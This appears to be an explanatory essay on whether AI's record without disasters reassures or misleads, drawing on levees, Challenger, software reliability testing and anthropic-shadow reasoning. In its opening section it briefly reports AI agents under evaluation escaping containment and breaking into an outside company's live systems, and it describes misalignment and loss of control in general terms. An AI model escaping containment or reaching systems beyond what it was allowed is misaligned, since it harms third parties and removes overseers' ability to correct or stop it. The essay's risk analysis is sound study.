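# Arguing from past technologies to AI risk: levees, nanotechnology, biotechnology and the absence of disasters

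## Two arguments from the absence of disasters

Artificial intelligence has not caused a global catastrophe, and people draw opposite conclusions from that fact. Some take it as a reason to worry less, because earlier technologies also prompted predictions of doom that did not come true, and AI seems to be another such case. Others are not reassured, because a long period without disaster can make people careless about a danger that remains. Both groups argue from cases outside AI, chiefly flood defences, nanotechnology and genetic engineering.

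A *clean record* is a period, or a number of trials, in which a feared disaster has not happened, even if smaller harms have. AI has already played a part in deaths. *What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster?* (2025) cites the case of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian whom a self-driving test car killed in 2018. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI escaped their containment and broke into the live systems of an outside company. Both events fall far short of the disaster at issue, which is usually *existential*, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

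*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes three ways that AI might do such harm. In accidents, people mean well but a system does damage that nobody foresaw. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause harm. In misalignment, an AI system knowingly acts against its developers' intent. If a misaligned system were capable enough, humans could lose control of it, meaning that they could no longer correct it or switch it off. A record without disasters is stronger evidence against the risk of accidents than against the risk of losing control, because software has had decades in which to fail by accident, whereas systems that might plausibly escape human control are very new.

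### The reassurance argument

The *reassurance argument* treats a clean record as a reason to worry less about future disasters. Spelled out, it needs four premises.

- R1. People predicted disaster from earlier technologies (or from earlier AI systems), and the record stayed clean.
- R2. Those technologies had real *exposure*: they spent enough time, in severe enough conditions, that a large danger would probably have shown itself.
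- R3. The disaster stayed away because the danger was small, or because people took countermeasures of a kind that they will also take against AI.
- R4. AI resembles the earlier technologies in the respects on which R2 and R3 depend.
- Conclusion: an AI disaster is less probable than the warnings alone would suggest.

Most people who use the argument state only R1 and leave the rest unstated. *Will AI Destroy the World?* describes a pattern in which "catastrophic predictions about new technologies overestimate harms and underestimate adaptation". Four of the examples just before that sentence are forecasts that personal computers, online commerce, the internet's economic impact and the iPhone would come to little. These forecasts underestimated a technology's success, so they give little support to the claim that people overestimate harms. Only the next example, the 1960s fear of mass unemployment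 from automation, is a prediction of harm.

A more careful version of the argument appears in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), an essay by Ben Landau-Taylor. It lists catastrophes that people expected over the past century: another industrial war after 1918, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution and runaway warming. Civilisation survived them all. Landau-Taylor argues that modern societies are so drawn to such stories that warnings become popular even when the case for them is flawed. This is a reason to trust the people giving the warnings less, rather than a reason to think the danger itself is smaller. If a culture predicts doom at a steady rate whatever the actual danger, one more prediction is weak evidence of danger. The essay claims no more than that, and it grants that each prediction needs judging on its technical merits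 and that technology's power to destroy does grow over time.

R3 leaves unstated a choice that matters a good deal in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that history gives substantial reason for caution about catastrophic predictions, and attributes this to the standards, regulators and professional habits that aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and other fields built up. On that reading, the record is reassuring because people took the danger seriously, so it supports confidence about AI only to the extent that people do the same again, and in time. It can't be used to argue that the precautions are unnecessary, because the good record depended on them.

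### The false-security argument

The *false-security argument* holds that a clean record misleads people into neglecting a danger that remains or grows.

- F1. A danger can remain, or grow, throughout a clean record.
- F2. A clean record leads people to treat the largest harm they have experienced as the largest harm possible, and so to prepare less.
- F3. AI is a case of this kind: a large danger remains or is growing behind its clean record.
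- F4. The people who make decisions about AI are dropping precautions, or failing to take them, because of that record.
- Conclusion: society prepares too little for an AI disaster.

Barkett and colleagues use F2 and F4 against the companies that build AI. They draw an analogy to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986 because cold had stiffened a rubber O-ring seal in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had documented O-ring erosion on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next flight easier to approve. Barkett and colleagues see the same habit in AI, where a model that passes its tests and does no visible damage in use becomes the baseline for a more capable successor.

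They call the step from "no disaster" to "safe" a "logically invalid inference". That is right if the step is meant as proof but too strong if it is meant as evidence, since a long run without accidents would be surprising if accidents were frequent. Their recommendation to treat earlier successes as "precedent rather than proof" is better put. They also admit that their three cases (the other two are the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes) show how such drift works but not how often it ends in failure. All three ended in failure, which is why investigators documented them so well. Landau-Taylor's list has the opposite bias, since it consists of predicted disasters that did not happen.

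### Where the arguments collide, and which cases test them

The two conclusions could both be true, because one is about how probable a disaster is and the other is about how well people prepare for it. The loudest warnings might exaggerate the danger while preparation still falls short of what a smaller danger deserves. R3 and R4, however, conflict directly with F3.

Recorded debates partly support this. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract premises from what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI risk, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, factual claims made up about 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements. Two thirds of the root disagreements were about forecasts or causation.

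One of their pairs sets Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and optimist, against Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superhuman AI is impossible. LeCun's premise is that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough in history, while Yampolskiy's is that an existential failure allows no second chance. They disagree here about whether the historical pattern extends to harms from which nobody recovers, which is almost exactly how R4 is worded.

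This dispute rests mostly on three cases from outside AI. Levees are embankments or walls that keep high water off low-lying land, and those of New Orleans gave way during Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of building objects molecule by molecule with molecule-sized machines. A famous fear, known as "grey goo", is that such machines might copy themselves without limit and consume the living world. Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different sources, and scientists can then put it into living cells. In the 1970s, some of these scientists feared that altered microbes might escape and spread disease, and they held off on certain experiments.

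| Premise | Case that tests it |
|---|---|
| R1: the warnings failed | Past alarms as a whole, counting ignored warnings as well as false ones |
| R2: there was real exposure | Molecular nanotechnology, where nobody has built the machine that people feared |
| R3: why the disaster stayed away | Recombinant DNA, where precautions and a small danger are rival explanations |
| F1 and F2: quiet can hide danger and breed neglect | Levees |
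| R4, F3 and F4: AI is like, or unlike, these cases | AI's own record so far |

Examples from outside AI cannot settle the last row. The levee example shows that F1 is possible, but assessing F3 requires examining AI itself.

The choice of past cases also partly explains why informed people disagree so widely about AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024), eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI spent eight weeks in 2023 considering each other's arguments. Afterwards, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 20%. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often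 led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

### Yudkowsky on floods and extinction

The levee example entered writing on AI and extinction risk through a 2008 chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, he reviews experiments on human judgement and considers how the errors they reveal might distort thinking about very large disasters, whether from AI or other causes.

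The levees appear in a passage on the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. In the textbook example, more English words have R as their third letter than as their first, but most people guess the reverse because words that begin with R are easier to recall. People misjudge risks in the same way. Disease kills about sixteen times as many people as accidents do, but subjects in a 1978 study judged the two death tolls to be about equal. A follow-up found that such errors correlated strongly (0.85 and 0.89) with how much space two newspapers gave to each cause of death.

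The argument then takes two more steps, the first of which concerns the size of hazards. In flood research, people behind new levees took fewer precautions, and average yearly damage rose. Yudkowsky infers from this that "the past experience of small hazards sets a perceived upper bound on risks". A society that has eliminated minor floods builds on the flood plain, while one that still has them guards against those and ignores the big one. A reader commenting on *Availability*, the blog version of the passage, added that one can often estimate large hazards from the pattern of small ones, but that a dam removes the small floods from the data.

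The last step, a single sentence, is that people may tend to underestimate the risk of an extinction event because humanity has never encountered one. According to a footnote, the Toba eruption some 75,000 years ago may have come close, long before written records. The claim is blunter in the blog version, which says that people do not recall events that have never happened and therefore give them a probability of zero.

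The chapter also has a cleaner illustration of F1 that involves no psychology, a hypothetical investment that earns $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 with 2% probability. It looks steadily profitable until the first loss, but it loses $10.20 per round on average.

### Explaining a bias and establishing a risk

If all of this is correct, it gives a reason why people might underrate the danger of extinction, but it does not show that the danger is large. If people put some risk at one in a billion and are ten times too low, the true figure is still only one in a hundred million. The bias, if it exists, indicates only the direction of the error, so the size of the danger has to be estimated from other evidence. The chapter therefore supports F2 but does not change the case for F3.

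Even the direction of the error is less certain for extinction than for floods. Researchers could tell that people on flood plains were underreacting because they turned down insurance that cost far less than the expected damage. There is no comparable price for human extinction. The flood evidence therefore supports little more than Yudkowsky's "may tend to."

Availability can also make people fear AI too much. The same experiments that show people neglecting dull dangers show them overestimating vivid ones, and few dangers are as vivid as a robot uprising. Yudkowsky complains in the same chapter that journalists cite the *Terminator* films as though they were documentaries, and warns that fiction can contaminate judgement. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, argues against the alarm on similar grounds, saying that human attention favours scary stories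 and that companies and commentators have learned to exploit this. The psychology of memorable examples can therefore be used to explain either too little fear of AI or too much, and we can't tell which explanation is needed without an independent estimate of the danger.

Both sides are strongly tempted to skip that estimate. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) sorts AI sceptics' arguments by the type of mistaken thinking they supposedly involve, and includes the argument that no catastrophe of this magnitude has happened yet. Labelling an argument this way does not refute it. Yudkowsky had already advised, rightly, that anyone who accuses an opponent of a psychological error should first demolish the opponent's factual errors, and that if there are none, the psychology hardly matters. Calling a novel about an asteroid strike morbid is no evidence of how often asteroids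 strike, which has to be estimated from astronomy and the historical record. The same objection applies to Landau-Taylor's account of the appetite for doom, and Landau-Taylor partly concedes it by asking for technical evaluation.

### Harm nobody foresaw and harm nobody has proved

Discussions of false security tend to conflate two kinds of surprise. Harm is *unanticipated* if nobody described it beforehand. The Castle Bravo nuclear test, another of Yudkowsky's examples, produced 15 megatons where physicists had expected four to eight, because they had left a reaction in lithium-7 out of their calculation. Harm is *foreseen but unproved* if someone has described it and proposed a mechanism, but the evidence does not yet settle whether it will happen.

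After a disaster, it is easy to mistake the second for the first. Scientists and engineers in Louisiana predicted in 2001 how a storm surge would overwhelm New Orleans's defences, according to *Is New Orleans Safer Now Than When Hurricane Katrina Hit 20 Years Ago?*, whose author had reported their forecast in *Scientific American*. Governments did almost nothing about it. A few days after Katrina, President George W. Bush said that he did not think anybody had anticipated the breach of the levees.

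An AI catastrophe of the kind people now argue about would also be foreseen, so the term "black swan", Nassim Taleb's name for a huge event that lies outside everyone's expectations, fits it poorly. Barkett and colleagues, who trace their approach to the sociologist Robert Merton's work on unanticipated consequences, acknowledge that AI developers have a research field warning them, which NASA and Boeing did not have at a comparable stage.

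The reassurance argument applies only to harms that someone foresaw, because it works by checking whether old predictions came true. The sensible response to unanticipated harm is general readiness. Yudkowsky cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's complaint that the US government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot" attacks, diverting resources from emergency services that could respond to any disaster.

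People can argue more specifically about a foreseen harm, because they can examine the proposed mechanism and look for a step that fails. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) says that the greater the potential damage, the lower the bar should be for taking a risk seriously. This principle helps people decide when a danger deserves attention, but not how probable it is.

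## How much a record without disasters proves

We can calculate how strongly a record without disasters bears on the probability of one by comparing how likely that record would be if the danger were real with how likely it would be if there were no danger. The record is strong evidence of safety if a real danger would almost certainly have caused a disaster by now, but weak evidence if a real danger would most likely not have caused one yet.

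### Forty quiet years

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the comparison exact:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the danger is real, divided by its probability if the danger is not real.

Suppose a technology has gone 40 years without a disaster. Before looking at the record, someone thinks it equally likely that the technology carries no risk or a 1% risk of disaster each year. With no risk, 40 years without a disaster were certain. With a 1% annual risk, their probability was 0.99^40, or about 0.67. The likelihood ratio of the 1% risk to no risk is therefore about 0.67, and the record raises this person's probability of no risk from 50% to about 60%.

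The same record counts for far more against a large risk, and for almost nothing against a small one.

| Supposed yearly risk | Chance of 40 quiet years at that risk | Probability of that risk afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 67% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 49% |

Forty years without a disaster practically rule out a rate of one per decade, but barely change how plausible a rate of one per millennium is. Lowering the probability of a 1% annual risk from 50% to 5% would take 293 years without a disaster. These figures quantify R2, the premise that earlier technologies had real exposure.

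The starting odds also matter. Someone who began 90% sure of the 1% risk would still be 86% sure of it after 40 quiet years, so two people can agree on the record, both reason correctly, and still disagree nearly as much as before. A shift from even odds to 60:40 against the risk doesn't make the danger negligible either. The person who began at even odds should have put the probability of a disaster within 40 years at about 17%, and should still put it at 13% for the next 40.

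### The rule of succession and the rule of three

A real risk could have any value, so comparing two candidates is artificial. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what follows if every failure probability between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at the start. After n trials without a failure, each candidate probability p keeps a weight of (1 − p)^n, which is the chance it gave to the record. Averaging p with those weights gives the *rule of succession*:

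probability that the next trial fails = 1 / (n + 2)

After 40 quiet years the answer is 1/42, or 2.4%. That is higher than the 1% in the example above because treating every value as equally likely means starting with an average risk of 50% a year, which hardly anyone would believe of a real technology. A record with no failures contains too little data to outweigh the starting assumption. Another common way of representing ignorance, which puts more weight on values close to 0 and 1, halves the answer to 1.2%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral starting assumptions give conflicting results when no failures have been observed, and recommends using whatever relevant knowledge one has.

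The *rule of three* avoids choosing a starting point, but it answers a different question, which is how large the risk could be before a clean record over n trials became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the limit is the risk p per trial at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for reasonably large n the limit is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) offered the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications in their series of operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death or complication can only put the risk below about 3%.

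For 40 years without a disaster, the upper limit on the risk is about 7.5% a year. A risk of zero is just as compatible with the record, so the limit should not be treated as an estimate. *The First Positive* describes a medical test that gave no false positives in 13,000 results. If its false-positive rate were at the upper limit of 3 in 13,000, a positive result would be right only 1.7% of the time, whereas if the rate were zero, a positive result would always be right. Cautious analysts sometimes use the upper limit in further calculations, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism.

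Both rules assume that the risk is the same in every trial and that the trials are independent. The first assumption is false for many technologies, because engineers remove faults, which makes later trials safer, or because people make the technology more powerful, which makes later trials riskier. It is easier to overlook when the second assumption is false. A thousand identical machines running for a year provide a thousand machine-years of experience, but if they all ran in the same mild weather, that experience is little evidence of how they would perform in a storm.

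### The space shuttle's 24 safe flights

*Challenger* broke apart on the space shuttle program's twenty-fifth flight. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the risk of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, Feynman remarked, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

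After 24 safe flights, the rule of succession gives a 1 in 26 (3.8%) risk of losing the next one. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 12.5%, although Eypasch and colleagues recommend it only above 30 trials, and the exact limit for 24 is 11.7%. To bring that limit down to 1 in 100,000 from flight experience alone, NASA would have needed 300,000 flights without a loss.

The record was compatible with a very wide range of risks:

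| Risk of losing the shuttle, per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 79% |
| 1 in 25 (from the history of solid-fuel rockets) | 38% |
| 1 in 9, later 1 in 10 (NASA's study in retrospect) | 7% |

Each trial without a failure adds only a little evidence of safety, and a single failure can outweigh all of them. The shuttle's 24 successful flights before the loss of *Challenger* did little to show whether the managers' or the engineers' estimate of the risk was right. If the two estimates had started out equally likely, the flights would have moved the odds only to 56:44 in the managers' favour. But the loss of *Challenger* was a thousand times more probable on the engineers' figure than on the managers'.

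The last row comes from a retrospective study by NASA's safety office. According to a press report on collectSPACE, the study put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and at 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which ended in the loss of *Challenger*. NASA's summary, *Shuttle Risk Progression*, explains that the analysts applied their current risk model and the knowledge gained from 30 years of flying to the earlier flights. The estimates depend on that model, but if they are roughly right, even the engineers were too optimistic by a factor of ten, and NASA needed considerable luck to bring the first 24 flights home.

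Managers could have looked beyond the shuttle's own short record. The range safety officer had studied earlier solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 25. Many of those failures happened on early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature rocket, and each shuttle launch used two. NASA officials disregarded this record because those rockets had carried no crew, yet they themselves relied on past flights when they cited the high success rate of crewed missions.

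Feynman's analysis of the shuttle's main engines is a good example of reasoning about a falling risk. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. Engineers were clearly solving problems, but he still allowed for one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, a risk of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

The shuttle engines also show that a clean record can depend on what counts as a failure. The US aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as one. When the shuttle's blades kept cracking, one suggestion was to count only a completely broken blade, because cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. By that definition, no engine had yet failed. Feynman accepted that the reasoning about slow cracks might be correct, but the definition left repeated warnings out of the failure record.

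### How near misses come to count as successes

Feynman argued that if the risk of losing a shuttle was anywhere near 1 in 100, flights should have shown troubles and near failures well before a disaster. Earlier flights had done so. The O-rings in the booster joints had eroded, which the designers had never intended, and on one flight the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. Officials wrote of "a safety factor of three" because a ring in a test had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Such a bridge has no margin of safety, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

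A Bayesian example with invented numbers illustrates the mistake. Suppose a sound joint shows erosion on 1% of flights and never fails, while a flawed joint shows erosion on 30% of flights and destroys the vehicle on another 2%. If NASA records a flight only as "returned safely", the likelihoods are 98% for a flawed joint and 100% for a sound one, so the flight is very slight evidence of safety. If NASA also records that the flight had erosion, the likelihoods are 30% and 1%, so the added detail turns the same flight into thirty-to-one evidence of a flaw.

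The sociologist Diane Vaughan's research on the Challenger disaster may explain why competent people kept the less informative version. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that she went to the archives expecting to find managers who had knowingly broken rules, but found an organisation that consistently followed its decision procedures. She used the term *normalisation of deviance* for the way departures from a norm gradually become part of how an organisation works, through production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture.

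In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes how the danger looked to the engineers at the time. A flight with little or no damage often followed one with damage, which persuaded them that their latest fix had worked. Incidents well outside the usual range seemed too odd to recur. Damage that did recur became familiar, so the machine seemed to be behaving as predicted. None of this depended on concealment, since everyone concerned knew about the erosion. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after years of treating strikes by insulating foam in much the same way.

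Experiments have found the same habit outside the shuttle programme. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure, or a near miss that avoided failure by chance. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one. In further studies, people who knew of earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not.

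Dillon and Tinsley considered whether these people were simply learning from the system's survival that it might be sturdier than they had thought. They found that people felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If the participants had been updating by Bayes' rule, that estimate should have changed.

The effect of a near miss also depends on how people interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling. People took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. In real evacuations, false alarms have not always made people complacent. Robin Dillon's *Close encounters* cites a study of South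 Carolina in 1996, where many people evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which then missed the state. When Hurricane Fran approached soon afterwards, the researchers found no sign that the false alarm had made people ignore the new warning.

Leaders can influence whether staff recognise near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that researchers studied records of anomalies on uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010 and found that staff recognised more near misses when managers stressed safety and the importance of the project. F2, the premise that a clean record leads to neglect, therefore describes a common tendency that organisations can counteract.

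### Hazards that appear only above a threshold

The calculations so far assume that a real danger could have struck at any time during the record, but some dangers can't strike until conditions pass a certain point. A sound bridge and a bridge that collapses under 30 tonnes will both carry five-tonne vans safely. Ten thousand safe van crossings therefore have a probability of 1 for either bridge, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds that the bridge is weak don't change. By the rule of three, those crossings put the risk to the next van below 3 in 10,000, but no number of van crossings can put a limit on the risk to a 40-tonne lorry.

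Exposure has to include the severity of the conditions as well as time. Years of low water are weak evidence that the flood defences of New Orleans would hold in a severe flood. Similarly, a record without AI disasters is weak evidence of future safety if the feared behaviour needs more capability than any system has yet had.

*Challenger* was partly a case of this kind. Engineers at the company that built the boosters had used data from earlier flights to advise against launching below 53°F, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F. Safe flights in warmer weather had therefore tested the seals much less severely than this launch would. But the seals had also eroded on earlier flights, so there were signs of the danger. The threshold argument has its full force only when nothing measurable changes before the threshold is reached, or when nobody knows what to measure. That is a demanding condition,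 since engineers can, for example, measure how far a bridge sags under a van and extrapolate to a lorry.

When people keep raising the stress on a system, a safe record can make it less likely that the system has a breaking point but make the next step riskier. Suppose the stress rises in ten equal steps, and there is a 50% chance that the system has a breaking point, equally likely to lie at any of the ten. The first step carries a 5% risk. Nine safe steps rule out nine of the ten possible places, so the probability that there is any breaking point falls from 50% to 9%. If there is one, however, it must lie at the last step, so that step carries a 9% risk, nearly double that of the first.

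The nine safe steps are grounds for confidence in the system, even though the tenth step is the most dangerous yet. When the risk is constant, each success lowers the estimated risk of the next trial, but here each success raises it while also strengthening the case that the system is safe overall. Which pattern applies depends on whether the next trial repeats earlier conditions or goes beyond them.

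### Why testing can't prove that software is extremely safe

Software engineers met these limits decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft, trains and nuclear plants. An often quoted requirement for critical equipment on civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years.

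Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a tester could conclude from the best possible news, a program that has run for a long time without failing at all. They assumed a constant failure rate and a tester with no prior opinion about it. After t₀ hours of perfect running, the probability that the program will run for another t hours without failure is then

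t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify even odds that the next thousand will also pass without failure. Reaching even odds for a billion hours would take a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

A tester can shorten the test only by starting with strong beliefs about the system. Littlewood and Strigini considered someone who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but who can test it for only a thousand. That person essentially has to believe in the million hours before starting. The test then adds almost nothing, and the confidence rests on whatever justified the earlier belief.

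Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to be found first. In tests of one command-and-control system, the estimated average time between failures rose about 3.7-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Every repair may also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires another long run of the program.

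A good record with similar products doesn't prove that a new one will be reliable either. Suppose a development method has produced extremely reliable software on all five projects that used it. By the rule of succession, the sixth still has a 1 in 7 chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this was optimistic, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

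Engineers in older fields get around this problem by building a part to withstand far more stress than it will meet, then trusting it under normal stress. This works because a heavier load is harder on a beam than a lighter one. Software usually has no comparable scale of stress, because it fails on particular, unobvious combinations of events. A program that survives a heavy workload may still fail under a light one. Measured reliability also applies only to the environment in which the program was tested, and a program that runs well at one site can fail often at another.

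Very reliable software may still be possible. Telephone switches in the US Bell system reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Statistics from many copies in use could demonstrate such reliability, but it is hard to know beforehand. A short clean record is little reason to think that a system is safe, but being unable to prove that it is extremely safe is also a poor argument that it is dangerous.

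Almost two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that their basic message was still valid. Faster and cheaper computers had made far longer simulated tests possible, but more of the doubt now concerned the tests themselves, such as whether the software that checked the results could be trusted. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what can be demonstrated, explaining that it depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

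### The anthropic shadow

Anyone who examines the historical record will find that humanity survived, however dangerous the past was, because extinction would have left nobody to examine it. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that this makes history misleadingly reassuring about catastrophes that could have killed everyone.

In their simplest model, P is the probability that a catastrophe, such as a gigantic volcanic eruption, occurs in a given period, and Q is the probability that humanity survives if it does. Humanity can reach the present either because no catastrophe occurred, with probability 1 − P, or because one occurred and people survived it, with probability PQ. Given that people are here, the probability that there was a catastrophe is

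PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is one half and Q is one tenth, the formula gives 1/11, although the true chance was 1/2, so the survivors' record appears to understate the danger by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. For events that would certainly wipe out humanity, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They criticise physicists who had argued that particle colliders are safe because the Earth has survived billions of years of more energetic collisions with cosmic rays. In their view, the Earth's survival can't support that conclusion, because no one would be around to notice if it had been destroyed.

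*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that humanity's survival is evidence of safety, because survival is much more probable if deadly events are rare. People could not have observed their own extinction, but Thomas argues that this makes no difference in itself, since what they ought to believe depends on the evidence they have. If the absence of past extinctions were no evidence of safety, the false-security argument would be much stronger.

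A simple example shows where the factor of 5.5 is wrong. Suppose humanity has lived through 11 periods with exactly one eruption in total, and each eruption has a 10% chance of leaving survivors. Was the chance of an eruption 1/2 per period, or 1/11, the frequency in the record?

- Among histories with survivors, exactly one eruption is about four times as probable if the chance was 1/2. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe.
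- Surviving all 11 periods has a probability of 39% if the chance was 1/11, but only 0.14% if it was 1/2. This favours the lower figure by about 280 to 1.

The combined evidence favours 1/11 by about 72 to 1. The calculation that produced the factor of 5.5 takes survival as given and leaves out how probable it was. Thomas calls this neglect of the base rate, and shows that the two effects cancel in general. The probability of k eruptions in n periods, all of them survived, is proportional to P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k. The factor Q^k is the same for every value of P, so it drops out of the comparison. That leaves the ordinary formula for estimating the bias of a coin, so the observed frequency remains the best guide to P.

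The anthropic shadow gets much of its appeal from an analogy with fishing. Someone whose net has six-inch holes catches only fish longer than six inches, and so learns little about whether the pond contains smaller ones. But the size of a net's holes doesn't normally depend on which fish are in the pond, whereas the existence of people today depends heavily on how often deadly eruptions occur. Thomas changes the story so that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in that pond. The wide holes are then evidence that the pond has no small fish. Survivorship bias works in the same way. A researcher who seeks out centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from the fact that none of them died young. If the researcher had picked the same people at random in their youth, their long lives would be good evidence for the diet.

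Thomas's other thought experiment adds an observer on Mars who faces no danger from Earth's volcanoes. She could have found that humanity had died out, but she finds that it has survived, which is clearly evidence for her about how often volcanoes erupt. A person on Earth has the same information about eruptions, apart from knowing "I am the one on Earth", and it is hard to see how that fact could bear on the frequency of eruptions.

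Philosophers can still contest one step. If a person imagines not knowing who they are, learning their identity can favour hypotheses on which fewer people exist, and some conclude from such arguments that doom is more likely than ordinary evidence suggests. Thomas replies that people should match their beliefs to known chances in normal situations, and that puzzles about total ignorance of one's own identity shouldn't change how they reason about coins and volcanoes. He notes that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow defends a similar view on different grounds, and admits that these choices are contentious. The reply seems persuasive, since otherwise a statistician's estimate of a coin's bias would depend on how many people its tosses bring into existence.

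In one prominent application, the dispute makes less practical difference than the dramatic statements suggest. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a co-author of *Anthropic Shadow*, estimated how often cosmic catastrophes sterilise planets, using a method meant to avoid the shadow's bias. They used the Earth's relatively late formation and put the typical interval between such events at 2.5 billion years or more. Thomas calculates that taking survival at face value gives at least 4.5 billion years.

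### Disasters that leave observers

Whoever is right about extinction, the anthropic shadow does not affect the record of disasters that people survive. If humanity is certain to survive a disaster (Q = 1), the model's correction factor is exactly 1, which means no correction. For a rare catastrophe that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving, the factor is only about 1.01. Burst levees, reactor accidents, shuttle losses and even epidemics that kill millions leave plenty of people to record them, so a lack of survivors cannot explain why such disasters are missing from a technology's record.

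Ćirković and colleagues limit the effect to hazards that could have destroyed humanity or its ancestors, that remain sufficiently uncertain, and whose frequency people estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby stellar explosions qualify to varying degrees, and astronomers can reduce the problem by using other evidence, such as direct counts of asteroids. Most human-made hazards don't qualify, because they are too recent for deep history to contain much information about them.

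That recency is a more ordinary but more serious limitation. Thomas agrees with an earlier analysis that, if *Homo sapiens* is 200,000 years old, humanity's survival so far is about a million times as likely under an extinction rate of 1 in 100 million a year as under one of 7 in 100,000. But that evidence concerns hazards that were present throughout, such as asteroids and volcanoes. By the rule of three, 200,000 years without extinction put the yearly risk from such hazards below about 1 in 67,000. For a technology that has existed for 40 years, only those 40 years count, and the same rule gives a limit of 7.5% a year.

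## What an analogy between technologies can prove

A young technology has only a short record, so people supplement it with the records of older technologies. Both sides argue by analogy in this way. The reassurance argument depends on AI resembling technologies that turned out well (R4), and the false-security argument depends on AI resembling dangers that stayed hidden (F3).

In an analogy, the *source* is the case that people reason from, and the *target* is the less known case that they reason about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form:

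1. The source and the target are similar in certain known respects.
2. The source has some further feature.
3. Therefore, the target has that feature too, or one like it.

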